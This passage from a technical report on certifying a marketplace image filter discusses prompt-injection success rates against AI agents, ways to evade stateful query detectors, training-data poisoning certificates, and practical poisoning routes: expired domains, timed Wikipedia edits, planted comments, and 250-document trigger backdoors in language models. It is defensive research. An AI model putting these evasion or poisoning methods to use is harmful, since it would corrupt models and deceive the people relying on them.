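| Independent until the first success, after which copies of that photo always pass | 45% | 75 |

The operator's claim allows 300 accepted photos in 30 days. On average, 500 sellers would use up that allowance in the first two cases, and four sellers would in the third.

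An average of 300 is also too high for a claim of "at most 300", because with independent attempts the count would exceed 300 in nearly half of all periods. To reduce that chance to 1%, the average has to be about 260. If a few sellers succeed every time, the count varies much more, because each of them adds 300 photos at once.

### Published success rates by number of attempts

Tests of AI agents provide some data on the effect of repeated attempts. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user, such as sorting email or writing software. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward private messages.

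Anthropic published such figures in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's capabilities and safety tests. Figures for two earlier models come from The Decoder's article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

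| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
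| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 33% within 200 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 7% within 200 | 66% |

The tests differ, so the table is not a ranking of models. In the last two rows, the first figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

Success grows with repetition in every row, but more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repetition adds little or nothing in scenarios where an attack nearly always works or never does. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, and the 7.5% is the relevant rate for an attacker who can choose the scenario.

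A safeguard can also look better by one measure and worse by another. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions. The share of attack attempts that succeeded in coding scenarios fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both differences may be due to chance.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises tests of each model, gives newer figures. On the benchmark with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 7.1% of cases against Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, compared with 83.2% against its predecessor and 1.0% against the larger Claude Opus 5.5. The 7.1% combines success rates of 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in the use of software tools and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen.

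In a separate test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios against Haiku 5.5. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, which means at most ten of the 10,800. Any successes could all be in one scenario or spread over as many as ten, and for a user who faces a persistent attacker, that distribution matters more than the overall rate.

These figures measure how well particular attacks worked. They aren't certificates, because a better attack might succeed on its first attempt. The benchmark with 15 attempts uses 1,130 existing attacks that had worked against several models. In the coding test of Opus 5, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models. But Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers risk detection with every attempt and usually can't practise on the exact task.

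With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. If these environments were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that the same attacker could break within ten attempts would be 2.3%. This result does not give a limit for 200 attempts per environment.

Few developers publish enough data for such comparisons. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts.

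The same test of Claude Opus 4.5 could support a claimed attack success rate of 4.7% if the attacker has one attempt, or 63% if the attacker has 100. A security claim therefore has to state the number of attempts, and the tests behind it have to allow at least that many. The marketplace could have testers make 300 attempts with each of 40 kinds of goods, and report both the total number of accepted photos and the number of kinds with at least one accepted photo.

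### Enforcing a query limit

The operator could include in its claim a cap of 300 attempts per seller in 30 days. A limit of ten uploads a day per account enforces this cap only if each seller has one account. The attack methods mentioned at the start, which need fewer than 1,000 queries, would take up to 100 days with one account. They would fit into 30 days with four accounts and into one day with 100 accounts. The daily limit would also block honest shops that list hundreds of items a day.

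Making accounts expensive works better than making uploads slow. Suppose the company closes an account after a moderator confirms that three of its photos show prohibited goods. A seller who needs 500 attempts on average would then use up about 167 accounts. If a verified account costs $5 on the black market, the first accepted photo would cost roughly $830. This may be too much for one seller of cheap goods, but a group can split the cost and all use the same photo.

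Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large campaigns that copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. According to the company, early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99 percent. That may make copying a large model uneconomic, but it would not be enough to stop evasion by an attacker who could once collect a million answers. After a 99 percent cut, that attacker could still collect 10,000, ten times as many as those query attacks need.

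A seller who prepares an attack on a surrogate model and then transfers it to the target needs hardly any queries to the target. The lowest success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on commercial systems was 22%. At that rate, five independent uploads would give a 71% chance of at least one success. The attacked systems had no certified defence, and a certificate would force the seller to make larger changes. But the experiments show why limiting uploads does not limit how much a seller can search on the surrogate.

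A query limit can still make the surrogate harder to build if the seller has to train it on the filter's answers, but it does not help if a publicly available image model is similar enough to the filter.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

Query attacks on classifiers usually submit many slightly different versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each image alone. Its detector used a neural network trained to measure similarity between queries, and it easily caught the best attacks of the time.

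*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes the rule such a detector follows for each user:

1. Store the user's first k queries.
2. When the next query arrives, compute its average distance from the stored ones.
3. If the average is below a threshold, report an attack and clear the store.

With k = 50, the detector can report at most one attack in every 51 queries. A seller who changes accounts after 50 uploads never triggers it. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to compare each upload with the uploads from all accounts, which would total 30 million photos after a month.

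According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a detector of this kind called Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%. When such a detector finds a query too similar to an earlier one, the system can reject the query or ban the account. According to the paper, similar detectors can also catch some attempts to copy a model, because certain copying methods build each query by slightly changing the last.

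The results hold only for attackers who ignore the detector. The 2019 paper that proposed the approach also introduced query blinding, a general strategy for getting a series of queries past such a detector. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that later attacks adjust the direction and size of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to cross the threshold. The company can respond by lowering the threshold, but then it flags honest users more often.

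Honest users already cause false alarms because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. This would happen often on a marketplace, where sellers photograph one handbag from five nearly identical angles and hundreds of shops upload the same manufacturer's picture. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would affect 1,000 uploads a day, so banning accounts automatically would be risky.

The detectors also look for near-copies, but a seller can take new photos of the same goods instead of retouching one image. These photos may be no more alike than photos from two unrelated shops. The marketplace should therefore test any detector with people who know how it works and are allowed to take new photos. It should not assume that a 0% attack success rate measured on retouched images also applies to new photos.

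Similarity search is more useful after a photo has been accepted. Once a moderator or a buyer reports it, the company can find its near-copies, remove them and block new ones. In the third case of the table, sellers averaged 75 accepted photos because they could reuse the first success for the rest of the month. If the company found each successful photo within a day and blocked every copy, the average would fall to at most six. But 500 such sellers could still get up to 3,000 photos accepted, ten times the operator's limit.

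## How a certificate against training-data poisoning is computed

The certificates so far take the filter as given and vary the photo. But the marketplace retrains its filter on past uploads, and some of those come from sellers who want it to make mistakes. A poisoning certificate therefore keeps the photo fixed and varies the training data. Let g(T, x) be the answer for photo x from a filter trained on the dataset T. A certificate with a poisoning budget of r establishes that

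g(U, x) = g(T, x) for every dataset U that differs from T by at most r examples.

Nobody can retrain the filter on every such U, because even one inserted photo could be any image. The most successful methods instead limit how much of the filter a single example can influence.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models that share no data:

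1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on that example. Use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a photo, run all k models and return the class with the most votes.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's and halve the gap. Rounded down, this is the poisoning budget.

Inserting or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one model. That model's vote may switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes.

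Suppose the filter has a third answer, "unclear", and 250 models cast 150 votes for "flag", 60 for "accept" and 40 for "unclear". After 45 changes, "flag" and "accept" could have 105 votes each, so the budget is 45 if ties go to "flag" and 44 if they go to "accept".

The hash must not depend on the rest of the dataset. If the company assigned photos by position in a list, inserting one photo at the top would move all the others to different parts. Training on the same data must also give the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

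Altering an example amounts to removing the old version and inserting a new one. The new version may hash to a different part, so one alteration can change two votes and use two units of the budget. A budget of 45 therefore covers 45 insertions but only 22 alterations.

The company doesn't need a clean dataset to compute the certificate. If sellers changed at most r examples, the clean dataset is one of the sets U that the certificate covers, so the filter gives the same answer it would have given without the poison. As with online certificates for photos, that answer may still be wrong.

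### What the budget costs

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median budget in the table is the number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The training times are how long one graphics card would take to train the models one after another.

| Data | Models | Median budget | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Total training time |
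|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% | 5.0 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 2.7 hours |

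The budget can never exceed half the number of models, so a large budget requires many models, which leaves each one less data to learn from. On MNIST, the combined vote of 3,000 models is still accurate, even though each is trained on only about 20 digits. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points and also reduces the median budget. Even the best CIFAR-10 budget, nine examples, is only 0.018% of the training set.

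Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried a larger dataset, the 1.28 million ImageNet training photos reduced to 64 by 64 pixels:

| Models | Largest possible budget | Accuracy | Right class among 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
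| 3 | 1 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

Wang and Feizi reduce the computation needed for training by making each network narrower as the number of networks grows. But using sixteen models lowers accuracy by 34 percentage points and protects against at most eight poisoned photos. The loss is smaller with 100 guesses per photo, which suggests that voting reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. A filter with two classes may be such a task, but the marketplace's filter must miss no more than 0.2% of prohibited photos.

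Real attacks often need more poisoned examples than the certificate assumes, since one is seldom enough to control a model. Wang and Feizi put a black square on 32 training photos and changed their labels to one target class. A single model then assigned 70% of test photos with the square to that class. Sixteen models together assigned only 23%, even though 32 is four times the largest budget they could certify. With 128 poisoned photos, the rates were 95% and 84%.

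Several later methods get larger budgets from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, whose training sets overlap in a structured way. The run-off election method adds a second round of voting. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the vote to graphs, where examples are linked, as in a network of buyers and sellers. Its hash assigns each link to a part according to the features of the two items the link connects, so changing one link or label affects only one part.

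### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Small budgets may be unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input reliably, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They do not specify the constant.

Suppose the marketplace trains on 30 million uploads and a good filter needs at least 30,000 of them. The limit is then on the order of 1,000 poisoned photos. It would double if the company had twice as much data or a method that learned equally well from half as many examples.

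Suppose the right answer for x differs between two possible worlds. Let δ be the share of examples that would have to change to make data from the first world look like data from the second. To tell the worlds apart, a learner needs a number of examples n on the order of 1/δ, because a much smaller sample will probably contain none of the examples that differ. To disguise one world as the other, an attacker has to change about δN of the N training examples, which is roughly N/n.

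Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks. One has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. Among N training examples, that input appears about N/m times, and the attacker only has to change those. The other two tasks are matching groups of inputs to their labels and separating round clouds of points. There is no proof for photos, and the argument assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them.

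If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The company can divide its data into N/n parts, each just large enough to train a good model, and the gap in votes then grows in proportion to N/n. To get a larger budget, the company has to train models that need less data.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training on more varied, automatically altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached their previous accuracy with half the data, and the budget roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy. Doubling a budget of nine still gives fewer than 20 examples in 50,000. On traffic signs, the models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the budget more than tripled.

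### Following the training process

Partition voting treats training as a black box. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses the training of one ordinary network. For every parameter, the method keeps an interval containing all the values that poisoning could have given it.

Training processes the data in batches and, after each batch, moves the parameters a little in a direction given by the batch's average gradient. For each batch, the method bounds every example's gradient over all the parameter values that are still possible. It then calculates how far n poisoned examples could shift the average and widens the parameter intervals to include that shift. If attackers may insert arbitrary examples, training also has to cap the size of each gradient.

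After the last batch, bound propagation checks whether every network whose parameters lie within the intervals gives the same answer for x. This is the earlier method, except that the parameters now have ranges too.

The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. It can cover slight changes to a large share of the data, which would immediately exhaust a partition budget. But the intervals are calculated from the worst case for each parameter separately, and no real attack can achieve all of these at the same time. The bounds therefore get looser with each training step, so useful guarantees often require larger batches or shorter training than usual. For changed labels on MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which the interval method did better than a vote of 3,000 models.

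Their n is also a limit on altered examples per batch. If n is five and all the altered examples could fall into the same batch, the certificate guarantees protection against only five in the whole dataset.

The method did better when most of the network stayed fixed. In a test on eye scans, Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last part of a network to recognise an additional disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining even if up to about 600 of the 6,000 labels in a batch were wrong. A follow-up, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), covers poisoning, unlearning (removing an example's influence from a trained model) and differential privacy (limiting how much a model may reveal about any single example) in one framework.

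### Attackers who can change only labels

Certificates get much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model in the vote can then learn from all the images without their labels, using only the labels from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 such models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a median budget of 392 changed labels and an accuracy of 89.0%.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) also looks inside each model. It uses the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained in a suitable way, gives the same predictions as a much simpler method called kernel regression. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, kernel regression's score for a photo is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels.

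Flipping the labels that contribute most to the score therefore does the most damage. Suppose the score is 0.6 and the two largest contributions are 0.2 and 0.15. Flipping the first label lowers the score by 0.4, to 0.2, and flipping the second lowers it by another 0.3, to −0.1. The certificate for one flip is exact because no single flip can change the answer, but two can.

The same information improves the certificate for a vote among models. Suppose ten models vote eight to two for "flag", and ties go to "flag". The attacker has to change four votes. The ordinary certificate assumes that one label flip is enough to change each vote, so it covers three flips. If changing each "flag" vote takes 40 flips, the certificate can cover 159. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified up to 26.5% more label flips in the median with ten such models than the ordinary method did with 1,000.

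The exact calculation holds for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. For the marketplace, a bigger problem is that the certificate covers only changes to labels. The seller who uploads harmless photos with a small logo adds new images with correct labels, so the certificate doesn't cover this attack.

### Poisoned data combined with a trigger

In the logo attack, the seller changes both the training data and the photo submitted later. A poisoning certificate for the photo without the logo covers only the changes to the training data.

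The company can deal with this online by computing the budget for the photo it receives, including the logo. If the sellers have stayed within that budget, a filter trained on clean data would have given the same answer. Wang and Feizi note that this stops a backdoor only if the logo doesn't already fool a filter trained on clean data.

An offline guarantee has to cover every combination of a changed photo x′ in B(x) and a changed dataset. Partition voting can provide one if each model also has an ordinary robustness certificate at x. Suppose 200 of 250 models vote "flag" with such a certificate. In the worst case, the trigger turns the other 50 votes into "accept", which leaves a gap of 150, so the budget is 75 if ties go to "flag". The certificates are harder to get than usual because each model is trained on only a small part of the data.

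Sosnin and colleagues get a joint guarantee by letting the parameters and the pixels vary within their ranges at the same time. In the eye-scan test, the trigger was harder to defend against than the poison. A change of 0.009 per pixel when the model was used pushed certified accuracy below 50%, even without any poison. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) bases its certificates on f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The squared Hellinger distance is one of them.

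### Certificates for generated text

Language models generate one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if poisoned training data can change the second. The number of possible texts is also enormous, and many changes to a text are harmless.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore separate two guarantees. Stability means poisoning cannot change the text, and validity means it cannot produce one particular harmful text. For stability, they use the ordinary vote on each token. For validity, they introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates how many models' votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win.

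Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 12 votes for "Sorry", six for "I" and two for "Sure", and ties go to "Sorry". Switching four models from "Sorry" to "I" changes the reply, so the stability budget is three. The attacker has to switch six models to make "Sure" win, so the validity budget for that word is five. For a longer harmful text, the attacker has to win every token, so the paper's choice to use the smallest budget among them is cautious.

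Ghitu and Wicker first tested agents that call outside tools. They divided 50,000 training examples for 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, on each part. In the median test case, the certificate guaranteed that poisoning up to 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, could not cause a switch to any other valid tool call. The largest number it could have covered was 250.

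The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics card, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made replies about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median budget to 163. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote.

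The second experiment used three models trained on human preferences between helpful and harmless replies, with 20 parts per model. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the certificate holds for the first token. In the last two columns, the attacker's target is the first token of a known unsafe reply.

| Model | No change, budget 5 | No change, budget 9 | No unsafe token, budget 5 | No unsafe token, budget 9 |
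|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 45.5% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 9.6% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 22.5% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

Run-off election raised the values in the second column to between 42% and 62%. Validity is easier to certify, but it rules out only text that somebody has written down in advance. A poisoned model could still give the same dangerous advice in other words.

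Ghitu and Wicker also ran real attacks that altered about 10% of the preference data, far beyond any certified budget. The attackers wanted the models to mention a company, a politician or a political topic whenever a prompt ended with a certain question. Voting reduced the highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

### One attacker, many inputs

Levine and Feizi point out that their certified accuracy assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against each test image separately. But the marketplace trains one filter on one dataset, so the attacker must use the same poisoned data against all the photos.

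Suppose three models, A, B and C, vote on three photos of prohibited goods, and ties cannot occur:

| Photo | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | accept |
| 2 | accept | flag | flag |
| 3 | flag | accept | flag |

Taking over one model can change the answer for any of these photos, so each has a budget of zero. But an attacker with one poisoned example can take over only one model. Taking over A gets photos 1 and 3 accepted but leaves photo 2 flagged. Taking over B or C also leaves one photo flagged, so the attacker can't get all three accepted.

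A collective certificate covers a whole set of inputs. It finds the largest number of predictions that any single attack within the budget could change, usually by solving an optimisation problem. It guarantees that the rest will stay the same but doesn't identify which ones. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) computes collective certificates for models trained on random samples of the data. In one test with 10,000 inputs, at the smallest attack size, separate certificates for each input guaranteed 9,230 predictions and a collective certificate guaranteed 9,348.

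*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the Lethal Dose Conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks on overall accuracy. The conjecture applies to one input at a time, but a single set of poisoned examples may be unable to affect many different inputs.

The operator's claim limits the total number of accepted photos, so a collective certificate fits it better than a list of separate budgets. But a seller who needs only one particular photo accepted can use the whole budget on it, so that photo's separate budget is the relevant one.

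Ghitu and Wicker report a much larger gain from collective certificates for text. At a budget of nine, the share of prompts protected against the unsafe first token rises to between 92.6% and 99.0%, from as little as 26.2% with separate certificates. These figures need checking, because the printed program maximises the share of prompts that the attacker changes, but the theorem uses the result as the share that stays safe. In the program, the attacker also can't influence models that don't yet vote for the unsafe token, whereas in the proof it can't influence the models that already do. For stability at the same budget, collective certificates made a difference of less than one percentage point.

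## From a certified poisoning budget to a claim about the data pipeline

A poisoning budget of 45 protects the marketplace only if sellers control at most 45 of the photos in the training data. A single seller who uploads ten photos a day exceeds that number within five days. To use the certificate, the company has to show how many examples an attacker can get through its data pipeline, the series of steps that turns uploads into a finished model.

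### Where an attacker gains examples

| Step | What an attacker can do | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Upload photos from many accounts | Identity checks, upload logs, a cap per seller |
| Labelling | Bribe a moderator or join a labelling contractor | A log of who labelled what, second labels on a random sample |
| Filtering | Make photos that pass, or get honest photos rejected | Fixed rules, a log of every rejection |
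| Deduplication | Upload near-copies so that honest originals disappear | A fixed rule on which copy to keep, a log of removals |
| Storage | Edit files with a stolen password | Access controls, signed checksums |
| Training | Change the file list or the training code | Code review, a signed file list |
| Release | Replace the finished model | Signed model files |

During collection and labelling, each account or moderator handles a limited number of photos, so the company can tolerate a few bad accounts or moderators. Somebody who can write to the storage system can change any number of photos, so a poisoning budget is little help there and the company has to keep attackers out altogether.

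Filtering and deduplication can multiply an attacker's changes. The certificate counts differences between training sets after these steps, but sellers upload their photos before them. Suppose the company keeps only the newest of several near-identical photos. A seller who uploads a near-copy of an honest shop's photo inserts one example and removes another, which uses two units of the budget. If one upload can change at most m examples in the processed data, a budget of r covers only r/m uploads, rounded down.

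If the company trains its quality filter on the uploads, m may be in the thousands, because one poisoned upload could change the filter's decisions about many others. The company can avoid this by judging each photo on its own with a fixed rule. It can also filter and deduplicate separately within each part of the partitioned data, so that one upload still affects only one model.

### Attacks on web data

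Many developers train on web data that they did not collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker could get examples into such data. Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, so each user downloads their own copy of the images. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

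For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. On the day another dataset, COYO-700M, was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. The attacker cannot change the captions, but Carlini and colleagues found that an attack can still work. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions suited their purpose. The model they trained on this copy gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases.

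Carlini and colleagues' second attack used Wikipedia, which many developers download as a snapshot. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when it will reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and make a harmful edit just before. They estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, though that figure ignores the bans and rate limits that would stop many of the edits. They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

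*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of deliberate contamination by tracing the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Two of the tools trap the crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained 564 documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One maze page was also in FineWeb, a published training dataset.

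Filtering may not remove such material. Zhang and colleagues found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, as did 95.0% of ordinary code. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the pass rate of the maze pages from 16.4% to 91.9%. The study shows that filters of this kind mostly check form, but not that any of this changed a model's behaviour.

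Attackers don't need their own websites either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would reach the training data:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments.
- 5.5% of those comments were on pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality.

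Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place 250 documents. An attacker who skips pages without comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into archived pages and did not have to get past a live site's spam protection.

### How many examples an attack needs

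Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. This was meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

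The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but not with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. The trigger also doesn't occur in clean text, so adding more clean text probably does little to contradict the poisoned rule.

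Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model on poisoned examples to make it answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though the team notes that there is little research on how practical this is.

The number of poisoned examples matters most for hidden behaviours of this kind. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poisoning affects a model's predictions on clean text and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore needs to poison a substantial share of the data, while a seller who wants one logo to get photos accepted may need only a fixed number of examples.

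The table compares these attacks with certified budgets from the previous section.

| Source | Task | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Attack: gibberish after a trigger | 250 succeeded, 100 failed |
| Carlini and colleagues | Attack: wrong label for one chosen image | 1,000 succeeded in 60% of cases |
| Levine and Feizi | Certificate: handwritten digits | 509 (median) |
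| Levine and Feizi | Certificate: traffic signs | 20 (median) |
| Levine and Feizi | Certificate: small colour photos | 9 (median) |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Certificate: choice of software tool | 249 (median) |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Certificate: replies trained on preferences | 9 (largest tested) |

The attack figures are not minimums, since a better attack might need fewer examples. The budget of 249 does not apply to the 250-document attack, even though the numbers are close, because the budget covers fine-tuning data and those 250 documents were in the pretraining data.

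Partition voting would severely limit the size of pretrained models. A budget of 250 requires at least 500 models. If the company divided the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts, each model would get 520 million. Souly and colleagues used a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, by which 520 million tokens are enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

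### Counting compromised sources

Attackers usually gain control of an account, a domain or a contractor, each of which can supply many examples. Partition voting can count these sources instead of individual examples if the company hashes the seller's account number rather than the photo. All photos from one seller then go to the same part and influence only one model. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proposes a related approach, source-based learning, which combines the influence of different sources during training rather than in a final vote.

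The earlier example with 250 models had a budget of 45. Suppose a group of sellers has five accounts and uploads ten photos a day from each for 90 days. If the company partitions by photo, their 4,500 photos will almost certainly reach all 250 parts, so the certificate no longer applies. If it partitions by account, the photos reach at most five parts, which is within the budget.

The budget then covers 45 compromised accounts, no matter how many photos each one adds, alters or deletes. Altering a photo no longer counts twice, because the new version stays in the same part as the old one.

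This helps only if accounts are hard to get. At the black-market price of $5 assumed earlier, 46 accounts would cost $230. A verified business or bank account would be a better unit, because one person can't easily get dozens of them. Partitioning by source may also make the models less accurate. If 100,000 sellers supply the data, each model learns from about 400 of them and may have no training data on goods that only a few sellers offer. More models will then vote wrongly, which reduces the budget.

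#### When one source dominates

Suppose a large reseller supplies 20% of all photos. If all the reseller's photos go into one part, that part is about 50 times the average size, and the other 249 models learn nothing from a fifth of the data. The company could spread the photos over 50 parts, but then an attacker with one stolen password could change 50 votes, more than the certificate allows. If the company spread them over ten parts, the certificate would still hold if the reseller and 35 other sellers were compromised. The company could also limit how many of the reseller's photos it uses.

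Labelling contractors can dominate in the same way. If one contractor labels every photo, compromising that contractor affects all 250 parts. If ten contractors label 25 parts each, one compromised contractor uses 25 units of the budget and leaves 20 for sellers, while two compromised contractors exceed the budget.

Partitioning web data by domain gives a false count of attackers, because one person can buy many expired domains or post comments on thousands of legitimate sites. If 250 planted comments survive filtering and each comes from a different domain, they will end up in about 158 of 250 parts on average.

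### Provenance records and signed datasets

A provenance record lists who uploaded an example, who labelled it and what each processing step did to it. With these records, the company can count the parts a suspected seller has reached. If it confirms the suspicion, it can delete the seller's photos and retrain only the affected model.

The company can't tell from its records how many sellers are secretly working together, or how many compromised sellers remain undetected. It could investigate a random sample, but to show with 95% confidence that at most 45 of 100,000 sellers are compromised, it would have to investigate about 6,300 and find none compromised. The investigators would also have to recognise an attacker whose uploads look harmless, as in the logo attack.

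Signed datasets provide evidence of whether files have changed since collection. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does, and signs the list of hashes. Users recompute the hashes and discard files that don't match. This stops the expired-domain attack. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers.

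But the check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can make a poisoned image match them. The marketplace can avoid the problem by storing and hashing each upload when it arrives.

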